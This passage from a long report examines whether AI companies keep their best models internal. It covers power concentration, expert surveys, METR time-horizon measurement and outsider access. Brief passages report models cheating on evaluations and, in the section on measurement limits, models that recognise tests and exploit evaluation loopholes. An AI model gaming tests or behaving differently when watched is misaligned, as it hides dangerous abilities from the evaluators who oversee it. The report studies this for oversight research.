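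Caution can also benefit a company commercially. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos made other organisations want it. *Release tension* (2026), a magazine article from the week after the announcement, calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool" and reports that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get the model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead.

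However, Amodei says Anthropic lost part of its lead by delaying Mythos, whereas the interviewees expected companies to hold models back to protect a lead. These claims don't conflict, because Anthropic lost time in which it could have sold a model nobody else had, but its own researchers could keep using Mythos throughout. Whether the company came out ahead depends on how much the model sped up their work. Anthropic's concern about hacking could have been sincere either way.

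Motives may also differ within a company. The staff who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, so a safety team might oppose a release and the finance department accept the delay for different reasons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders can't readily see.

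A clearer test would be a case in which safety and competition would lead a company to different decisions. For example, a company might have enough chips to serve a model that was far better than its rivals' models at AI research, and that its own tests and outside evaluators had found safe. If the company still kept that model internal, safety would be a poor explanation. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 clearly meets all those conditions.

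## How worried are researchers about concentration of power?

When a company keeps a research-capable model to itself, its rivals may catch up within months or never. Field and colleagues count the fear that rivals will never catch up as a worry about power concentration. They found it in only 6 of their 25 transcripts, although their abstract lists it among the concerns that interviewees raised most often. In larger surveys, the share of respondents with a similar worry ranges from about 4% to over 70%, largely because the questions differed so much.

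### How one company could stay ahead permanently

The argument has five steps:

1. A company, country or other group is the first to get a research-capable model.
2. It uses the model to speed up its own research and doesn't share it.
3. Its next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further.
4. It pulls ahead faster than anyone else can catch up.
5. It ends up with lasting control over how AI develops.

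Participant 8, a former frontier company employee, was particularly concerned about the last step and described a "winner-take-all" dynamic.

The fourth step is less obvious than it looks. Suppose each company's speed depends only on how good its own models are. Company A gets a research-capable model in January, and its pace doubles. Company B is three months behind, so its pace doubles in April. By then A has made six months of progress at its old pace, so by that measure its lead has doubled. But B now moves as fast as A did and reaches A's April position in July, so it is still three months behind.

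The same holds for any pattern of acceleration. If A's level at time t is C(t) and B follows T months later, B's level is C(t − T). The difference in ability, C(t) − C(t − T), grows as progress speeds up, but the delay T stays the same. On these assumptions, B eventually reaches every level that A has reached. To gain permanent control, A would have to slow B down or use its temporary advantage to do something B could not undo.

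A could slow B down by no longer sharing its research and models. Rivals normally learn from what a leading company publishes and releases, so B may then progress more slowly than A did at the same stage. A could also use its higher income to outbid B for chips. Computing power came up in 11 interviews as a possible limit on automated research, and Field and colleagues note that access to it also raised concerns about market concentration.

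Political influence could make a temporary lead last longer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks and explain their ratings. The reasons experts gave for why some risks would persist included economies of scale in computing power, the advantages of access to the best models, and feedback between commercial and political power.

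Some recent evidence supports the third step. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They based this estimate on scores from well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

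Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. If he is right, Anthropic can slow its rivals by withholding what it knows.

### Could rivals catch up?

OpenAI's quick response to Mythos and the four-month gap between freely downloadable and commercial models suggest that leads have so far lasted only a few months. This supports the interviewees in three transcripts who doubted that companies could keep an advantage through secrecy.

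But these gaps are between models that outsiders know about, and the gaps between internal models could be longer or shorter. Also, if AI development has become twice as fast, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace.

Many interviewees also doubted, on technical grounds, that research would keep accelerating. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Participant 17, a doctoral student, argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas are valuable. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, but the best research ideas are exceptions.

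A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If carrying out ideas takes half of researchers' time and AI makes that half ten times faster, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only go twice as fast. If AI could speed up 90% of the work, the limit would be ten times. A three-month lead would therefore be worth at most six months of progress at the old pace if AI can speed up half the work, and at most two and a half years if it can speed up 90%.

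METR's estimate is consistent with either case, because a company whose research has doubled in speed could be near its limit or just starting to accelerate. Participant 6, a frontier company employee, expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened, which would at least give rivals and governments more time to react.

If rivals keep up, no single company will control AI, but a handful still might. Three companies that stay within four months of each other could together have far more power than anyone else. The winner-take-all argument is therefore only one reason to worry about concentrated power, and some people who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion may worry for other reasons.

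Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. However, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate all the information people get. A company could have that influence through a model everyone uses.

Saeri and colleagues cite another argument, which applies even if many companies sell equally good models. Those in power currently need other people's labour, thinking and consent, so people can limit their power by striking, taking their money elsewhere or voting. These checks could weaken as AI replaces human work.

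### What the 2025 interviews counted

In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that the most frequent concerns were power concentration and "AI-augmented progress accelerating behind closed doors". The counts in their results are quite different:

| Concern about automated AI research | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| It amplifies other AI risks | 18 |
| Society and institutions can't adapt fast enough | 17 |
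| It concentrates power | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure wins out over safety | 3 |

Field and colleagues describe the first two as the most prevalent concerns and attribute the other three to "some participants". Progress behind closed doors isn't on the list. In their conclusion, they again emphasise the amplification of other risks and don't mention power concentration.

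The abstract and the results also give different counts of how many interviewees expected the best systems to stay internal. In both cases, the abstract makes secrecy or power look more prominent than the results do.

The count of six may not include every worry about power, because Field and colleagues report two such worries outside their list of risks. Concerns about market concentration came up in discussions of computing power, and some interviewees thought that enforcing strict limits on AI research would itself require authoritarian control. A broader count might explain the abstract, but it would have to be almost three times as large to match the 17 transcripts about slow adaptation.

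The wording of question 10 also favoured the most common answer, that automated AI research would amplify other risks. The interviewer asked every participant whether they saw any risks from such research, "or ways in which you see ASARA significantly amplifying other risks", but none of the prepared questions mentioned concentrated power. The two concerns can also overlap. Participant 2, for example, described self-improving AI as "kind of like a superset worry", and a person who thinks it makes every risk worse may well count concentrated power among those risks. The counts therefore don't show that three times as many interviewees worried about amplification as about concentrated power.

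### What larger surveys found

O'Donovan and colleagues asked the most open question, about people's greatest worry. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.9% (about 145) mentioned control by a few dominant actors, 2.1% criticized large technology companies, and 0.6% were about transparency. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, while 3.4% of answers were about existential risk, such as human extinction.

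These figures depend partly on how the team grouped the answers. Power concentration and technology companies, combined with inequality (3.8%) and development for profit (3.2%), could total up to 13%, which is more than malicious use alone. The 13% is a maximum because one answer could count towards up to three categories. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, so harmful or careless use is still well ahead when similar categories are combined on both sides.

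Other categories may also include some worries about power. One answer that the team classed as malicious use was partly about armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations". Karanam, who did most of the classification, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who worried about misuse gave specific cases, so it was often unclear who they thought would be responsible.

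Saeri and colleagues found much more concern in a Delphi study they ran between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The 272 participants included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, all with experience or publications in AI governance or risk.

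Each participant chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues defined it as power and resources gathering in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems, and leading to greater inequality. This definition is broader than the winner-take-all argument, and some participants may have chosen the risk mainly because they were worried about inequality.

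Participants also estimated the harm from each risk they considered themselves knowledgeable about. On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12–25%). With cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or political damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

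The 18% is unreliable as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about risks in their own field. They also found particularly strong disagreement about the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation, which has no historical record to help estimate it.

AI Impacts' surveys produced the highest percentages. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about 11 scenarios over the next 30 years. According to TIME's *Katja Grace*, one was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", and another was that AI would worsen inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of respondents had "substantial" or "extreme" concern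 about each. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* puts the figures at 73% for authoritarian use and 71% for inequality.

Neither scenario is quite about AI companies gaining power. A government could control its population with AI it had bought, and inequality could grow even if thousands of companies shared the profits.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts recruits through academic publications and these companies now publish less. AI Impacts' page on the survey gives no results for the authoritarian or inequality scenarios.

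Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. That question is about humanity as a whole losing power, not a few people gaining it at everyone else's expense.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked more directly about the distribution of AI, but most of its respondents weren't AI researchers. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR members and foreign policy institutes in spring 2026. Of the 232 people who gave their profession, 17% (about 39) worked in AI or computer science research.

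CFR asked how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46% of respondents leaned towards fewer actors, and only 10% placed themselves near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents who expect few actors think progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of data and computing power, which few can afford, while those who expect many actors foresee breakthroughs that make frontier models cheaper to build.

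Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. Since 41% of the people who gave their age were 65 or over, a majority of a younger sample might well have expected concentration.

Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* also reports that 75% of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments. Respondents could expect power to become concentrated without being worried about it, but they also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them, as one of their main concerns.

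### Why the percentages differ so much

| Source | What respondents did | Relevant answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Wrote down their greatest worry | A few dominant actors control AI | 3.9% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Chose three of 24 risks | Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| The 2025 interviews | Discussed risks in conversation | Power concentration | 24% (6 of 25) |
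| Brandt and Segal | Made a prediction on a scale | Few actors can build frontier AI | 46% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Rated 11 scenarios | Authoritarian rulers use AI for control | 73% |

The similarity between the second and third rows is a coincidence. The others differ partly because the surveys let people express different numbers of worries. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one, and even with some answers counted in several categories, the percentages add up to about 137%. In the Delphi study, everyone had three choices, so the percentages should add up to 300%. AI Impacts set no limit, so a respondent could express extreme concern about all 11 scenarios. It reports that at least a third of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each one.

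A list also reminds people of risks they might not have thought of. Someone given an empty text box writes whatever comes to mind first, which in 2024 may have been a recent news story about fake videos. The same person might rate authoritarian control as an extreme concern if they saw it in a list.

These effects can produce very different results from the same people. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 70 are substantially concerned about concentrated power. If they each pick three risks from a list, 24 include it. Eight consider it the greatest risk of all, but when they answer in their own words, four of them describe it in a way that ends up under "inequality" or "misuse". A survey could then truthfully report 70%, 24% or 4%, without anyone having changed their mind. (These numbers are invented.)

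In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, a majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and a large majority worried that some people would benefit from AI more than others. Yet when asked for their greatest worry, only 3.9% wrote about power concentration and 3.8% about inequality. Most of these researchers seem to have been concerned about who controls and benefits from AI, even though few considered it their greatest worry.

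The results are more consistent when each is compared with the average for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues used 51 categories, so the average category got about 2.7% of answers, and power concentration got 1.4 times as much. If each Delphi participant had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, and power centralisation got 1.9 times as much. In AI Impacts' survey, authoritarian control ranked below misinformation (86%) and manipulation of public opinion (79%). Concentrated power is therefore a fairly common worry among these groups, but it did not rank first in any of the three surveys.

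The format can't explain all the differences, because the surveys also had different respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers in general, while Saeri and colleagues chose people who work on AI risk. The surveys also span October 2023 to June 2026, a period in which AI companies became much larger and their models much more capable.

### Is the worry about secrecy?

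None of these larger surveys connects concentrated power with companies keeping their best models internal. Saeri and colleagues come closest by mentioning access to powerful AI systems in their definition of the risk, but a participant could choose that risk while expecting companies to sell every model. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate worries about transparency with an answer about how developers train "widely used models", which by definition aren't secret.

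CFR's question is about who can build frontier AI, whether or not they let others use it. It would count as diffusion if dozens of companies each kept an excellent model to themselves, and as concentration if two companies sold the best models to anyone.

Only the 2025 interviews directly link secrecy to researchers' worries, and the worry there is mainly about oversight. Participant 25, who works at a nonprofit, called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because "there's just less information". Others who expected internal use tended to share this concern, which people can have even if they don't expect any company to pull far ahead of its rivals.

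Field and colleagues don't report how many of the six interviewees who raised power concentration were among the ten who clearly expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect two or three people to be in both groups, and there would be five or six only about 2% of the time. The overlap could therefore have revealed a strong connection even in such a small group.

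## What can outsiders measure without access to the best systems?

Interviewees who expected companies to keep their best models internal worried mainly that outsiders would have less information. Outsiders can usually test a model within weeks or months of its release. If the model stays inside the company, outsiders must rely on the company's own figures, on what an invited evaluator is free to publish, or on extrapolating from older models.

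### How METR measures a model

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, and it came up in several of the 2025 interviews. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

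METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. **Collect tasks.** Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. Some are private, so whoever hosts the model must agree not to keep a copy of them.
2. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) This needs nothing from the AI company.
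3. **Set up the model.** METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and tries it on a small practice set. If the model is unreleased, the company has to provide access, and METR has to arrange access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface.
4. **Run the tests.** The model makes six separate attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. It has to stay available throughout and be able to produce enough text to finish.
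5. **Check for cheating.** Models sometimes find a way to get a good score without doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. For this they need a record of what the model did.
6. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

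All this takes at least one or two weeks. Outsiders need little more from the company than paid access if the model is on sale. If the model is internal, they can still write the tasks and time people doing them, but they need the company's help for the rest.

### When outsiders find out

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when only Anthropic could use the model. It added the result to its public chart on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model and a month before a version was released to the public. METR's policy is to publish a result once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, so it evidently treated the announcement as making the model public.

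Early access can remove the delay between a model's release and its measurement by outsiders. METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's o3 on its release day, 16 April 2025, so it must have tested the model beforehand. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not add a time horizon for it until February 2026.

METR can't test all of the most capable models, so it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of them. In August 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all of them available to customers.

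Outsiders began testing GPT-6 Astra soon after OpenAI released it in September 2026. The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of how well the model does when it can't write out its reasoning. On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week. Astra had been on sale for 11 weeks by then.

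Outsiders usually can't look up independent scores for models that companies keep internal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's November study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so other researchers can't place these models precisely on their own charts.

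The Epoch Capabilities Index also can't include models that have no published results, because it combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The public charts depend on one another. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so any delay at METR affects both organizations' charts.

Outsiders can lose access to old models too. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

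### How far do public figures understate the frontier?

If time horizons double every d months, and the best internal system is L months ahead of the best released one, public figures understate the frontier by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The right value of d is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a reasonable round number for recent progress, and Participant 1, a frontier company employee, was using it for planning in 2025. Faisal cites 3.6 months from METR's November update.

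The calculation is simpler for the Capabilities Index because the frontier score has been rising at a roughly constant rate. Epoch AI estimates that rate at about 14 or 15 points a year, and the table uses 15.

| Internal lead | Time horizon understated by (4-month doubling) | Time horizon understated by (7-month doubling) | Capabilities Index understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 points |
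| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times | 5 points |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 7.5 points |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 15 points |

If the best public model can complete ten-hour tasks half the time, an internal model two months ahead can probably complete 14-hour tasks at that rate, and one six months ahead could complete 28-hour tasks. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so a gap of 7.5 points would be nearly half the difference between them.

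These averages assume smooth progress, but individual models can jump ahead of the trend. On 20 April 2026, the longest published 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been using since February, turned out to have a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public figure was therefore too low by a factor of about two, which is equivalent to a lead of about four months if horizons double every four months. The actual delay between internal use and METR's publication was about two and a half to three months.

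A constant lead doesn't change the growth rate that outsiders measure. If every model is released four months late, the public trend line is four months behind but just as steep. The slope changes only if the lead changes. Suppose time horizons double every four months inside companies, but the internal lead grows from two months to six over a year. The public frontier then advances by only eight months of progress in 12 months. Outsiders would measure a doubling time of six months and might conclude that AI progress was slowing down, when in fact companies were waiting longer to release their models.

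There is some evidence that leaving out internal models has hidden an acceleration. In its technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both numbers come from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index.

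The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But including the internal models also affects how people interpret the trend. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. He thinks that argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

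### How much more do company employees know?

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck estimated the advantage of working inside a frontier company. He compared a job there, with access to the company's private information, to a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He thought the two would be equally useful for learning things that help make AI go well when n was about 2.5.

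This number is a guess. Buck says it is similar to the median view of company staff he has asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do "a proper survey". He is also an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to frontier company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what seem to be important secrets. The equivalent number would probably be higher for someone who relies on published scores.

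Buck's figure of 2.5 months estimates the value of all safety-relevant information, so it would be a mistake to use it as the internal lead in the formula above. He thought the most important information was how companies train models to behave well and deal with problems that come up, followed by early knowledge of what models can do, with secret algorithms last.

He did think capability leads had been longer in the past. His examples were GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, which the company kept secret for ten months. Competition had since pushed companies to release models sooner. Even with Mythos, which Anthropic hadn't yet released to the public when he wrote, outsiders could read test results about a month after staff began using the model.

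Buck expected this to change if one company pulled ahead because its AI was speeding up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, so the gap between its public products and its internal systems could grow. In November 2026, METR found three unreleased models at a company that was improving its models twice as fast as before. That looks more like this scenario than the situation Buck was describing.

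### Can outsiders check how much research AI is doing?

Companies have started publishing their own measures of how far they have automated AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities.

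These measures are useful because they cover work outsiders can't see. But outsiders can't check which projects Anthropic counted, how it weighted a large project against a small one, or whether another person would agree on who led each one. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and even a modest error rate can inflate the result substantially. As a made-up example, suppose Claude leads 20 of 100 equally important projects. If the rating model misses two of these and wrongly adds eight of the other 80, the index will be 26% instead of 20%.

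Both companies also chose what to measure. An outside team with a copy of OpenAI's tasks could test whether the system passes them, but not whether the tasks are typical of OpenAI researchers' daily work.

Asking employees doesn't help outsiders much. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made about 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company as a whole would work only twice as fast.

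METR (2026) had raised similar problems earlier in the year, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

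With more access, METR could go beyond criticising the method and check Anthropic's August risk report in a way that readers of the public version could not. For its November study, it compared the public version with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

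In 2025, Participant 25, who works at a nonprofit, said the most useful thing would be to "directly measure uplift at frontier companies". METR's November study is a step in that direction.

Outsiders can also test directly how well public models do research. In July 2026, METR had six models attempt a well-known challenge in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared what people and models spent to get the same improvement. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

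GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the other models did worse. The budget below which a model was better value than a human ranged from $0 to $3,300. This test measures research ability more directly than a company's survey does, and anyone with enough money could repeat it. But METR could only test models it had access to, and a company's own researchers may be using a better one.

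Company data can make AI look less impressive than public tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than people had predicted by extrapolating METR's trend. Anthropic had not released comparable data.

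Public time horizons can therefore underestimate the best internal model's test results and still overestimate how much work it can do unaided, so we can't multiply a published figure by 1.4 or 2.8 and treat the result as the length of project a company can hand over to AI.

### Forecasts that depend on published scores

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added Mythos Preview, at just over three hours, three days before the survey closed on 11 May.

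When the survey opened, a model already existed that performed close to the level the experts predicted for the end of the year. Anthropic's staff could have known this, and METR had been testing the model since March, but most forecasters had no way to know. Someone with inside information could have made a more accurate forecast without having better judgement.

An internal lead also makes it harder to tell afterwards which forecasters were right. If the best internal model had an 80% time horizon of ten hours on 31 December, and public figures were six months behind, a four-month doubling time would put the best published figure at about 3.5 hours. The median superforecaster's prediction would appear to be exactly right, but it would understate the frontier by a factor of almost three.

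A short delay before release matters much less for forecasts of distant dates, such as the median expert's estimate of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon. If a company reached that horizon in early 2029 and released the model six months later, the forecast would hardly be affected.

The Forecasting Research Institute also makes release part of its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a "commercially available" system that outperforms very good professionals in essentially every non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that met every other requirement but stayed inside a company would not count. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI by this definition exists, and if so, expected it in 2050.

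Extrapolating from public data can also fail when progress is faster than expected. In 2025 Participant 1 told Field and colleagues that you could put METR's trend "on a calendar", and that reaching a 40-hour time horizon might take another five doublings. If each doubling took four months, that would happen around April or May 2027. If METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, a public model reached 40 hours seven or eight months early.

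We can't tell how much of that error came from an internal lead in 2025. Participant 1 may have started from too low a number. METR's published horizon for GPT-5 was already 2 hours 17 minutes, and the same method gives a date in early 2027 when it starts from that figure. METR also added much longer tasks in November, so the new figure isn't strictly comparable with the old ones.

### Is secrecy itself a sign of rapid progress?

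Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, thought that companies using very advanced systems only internally would indicate a fast takeoff, in which AI improves extremely quickly. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, so it may think the model is worth more for its own research than as a product, and its staff know better than anyone how much the model is speeding up their work.

Outsiders can reasonably watch for models that companies withhold, but this sign is hard to interpret. Companies gave safety reasons for most of the models they held back in 2026, and a model can also be too expensive to serve, so a company might keep a model internal even if it contributed little to research. Outsiders also can't tell that a model is being withheld unless they know it exists.

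Without that knowledge, outsiders would mainly notice a lack of new results. Suppose the best published scores stopped improving for six months in 2027. Progress might have slowed, or companies might have stopped releasing their best models, as Anthropic did temporarily in November 2026. The chart of published scores would be flat in either case. If horizons kept doubling every four months inside the companies, published figures would fall behind by another factor of 2.8 in those six months.

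### Problems that access wouldn't solve

A flat line could also mean that models had become too good for the test. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

To find a model's limit, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. An internal lead of six months would be a much smaller source of error than this uncertainty. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tests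 it was using in mid-2026.

The outside researchers who tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning had the same difficulty. The model solved nearly every task, so they could only estimate that its time horizon was between eight minutes and an hour.

Harder tests are expensive to make, partly because people have to do them too. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even the measured times come from a small and biased sample. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model hadn't changed. That is more than the 41% by which a two-month internal lead would make public figures too low.

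METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results show how much tests of checkable work can miss. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to test is part of AI research, so a model might have a time horizon of a week on well-defined tasks and still need people to decide what it should work on.

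Some models also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An evaluator given access to a company's best internal model would have this problem too, and probably to a greater degree if more capable models are better at recognising a test.

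## What access do outsiders have, and what do researchers want?

Outsiders can't measure an internal model without access to it, though access doesn't solve every measurement problem. They currently get access almost entirely by agreement with the companies. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on automated AI research. Those sceptical of limits often wanted companies to be more open about what they were doing.

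### Why interviewees disagreed about red lines

Field and colleagues define a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments. The interviewer asked participants whether automated AI research should have any red lines. In an optional follow-up, the interviewer suggested an international treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Interviewees were divided, and even supporters of red lines saw three difficulties with them.

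One problem is how to define a red line. If a government banned "autonomous self-improvement", a company could argue that its model wasn't autonomous as long as an employee approved each training run. The government could instead ban any model that scores above 80% on a particular research test, which is much easier to check, but a model could be dangerous at 79% or harmless at 85%. Participant 24, the forecasting researcher, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people are worried about.

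Another difficulty is verification. Participant 5, a frontier company employee, thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some interviewees thought enforcement would require more surveillance than they could justify.

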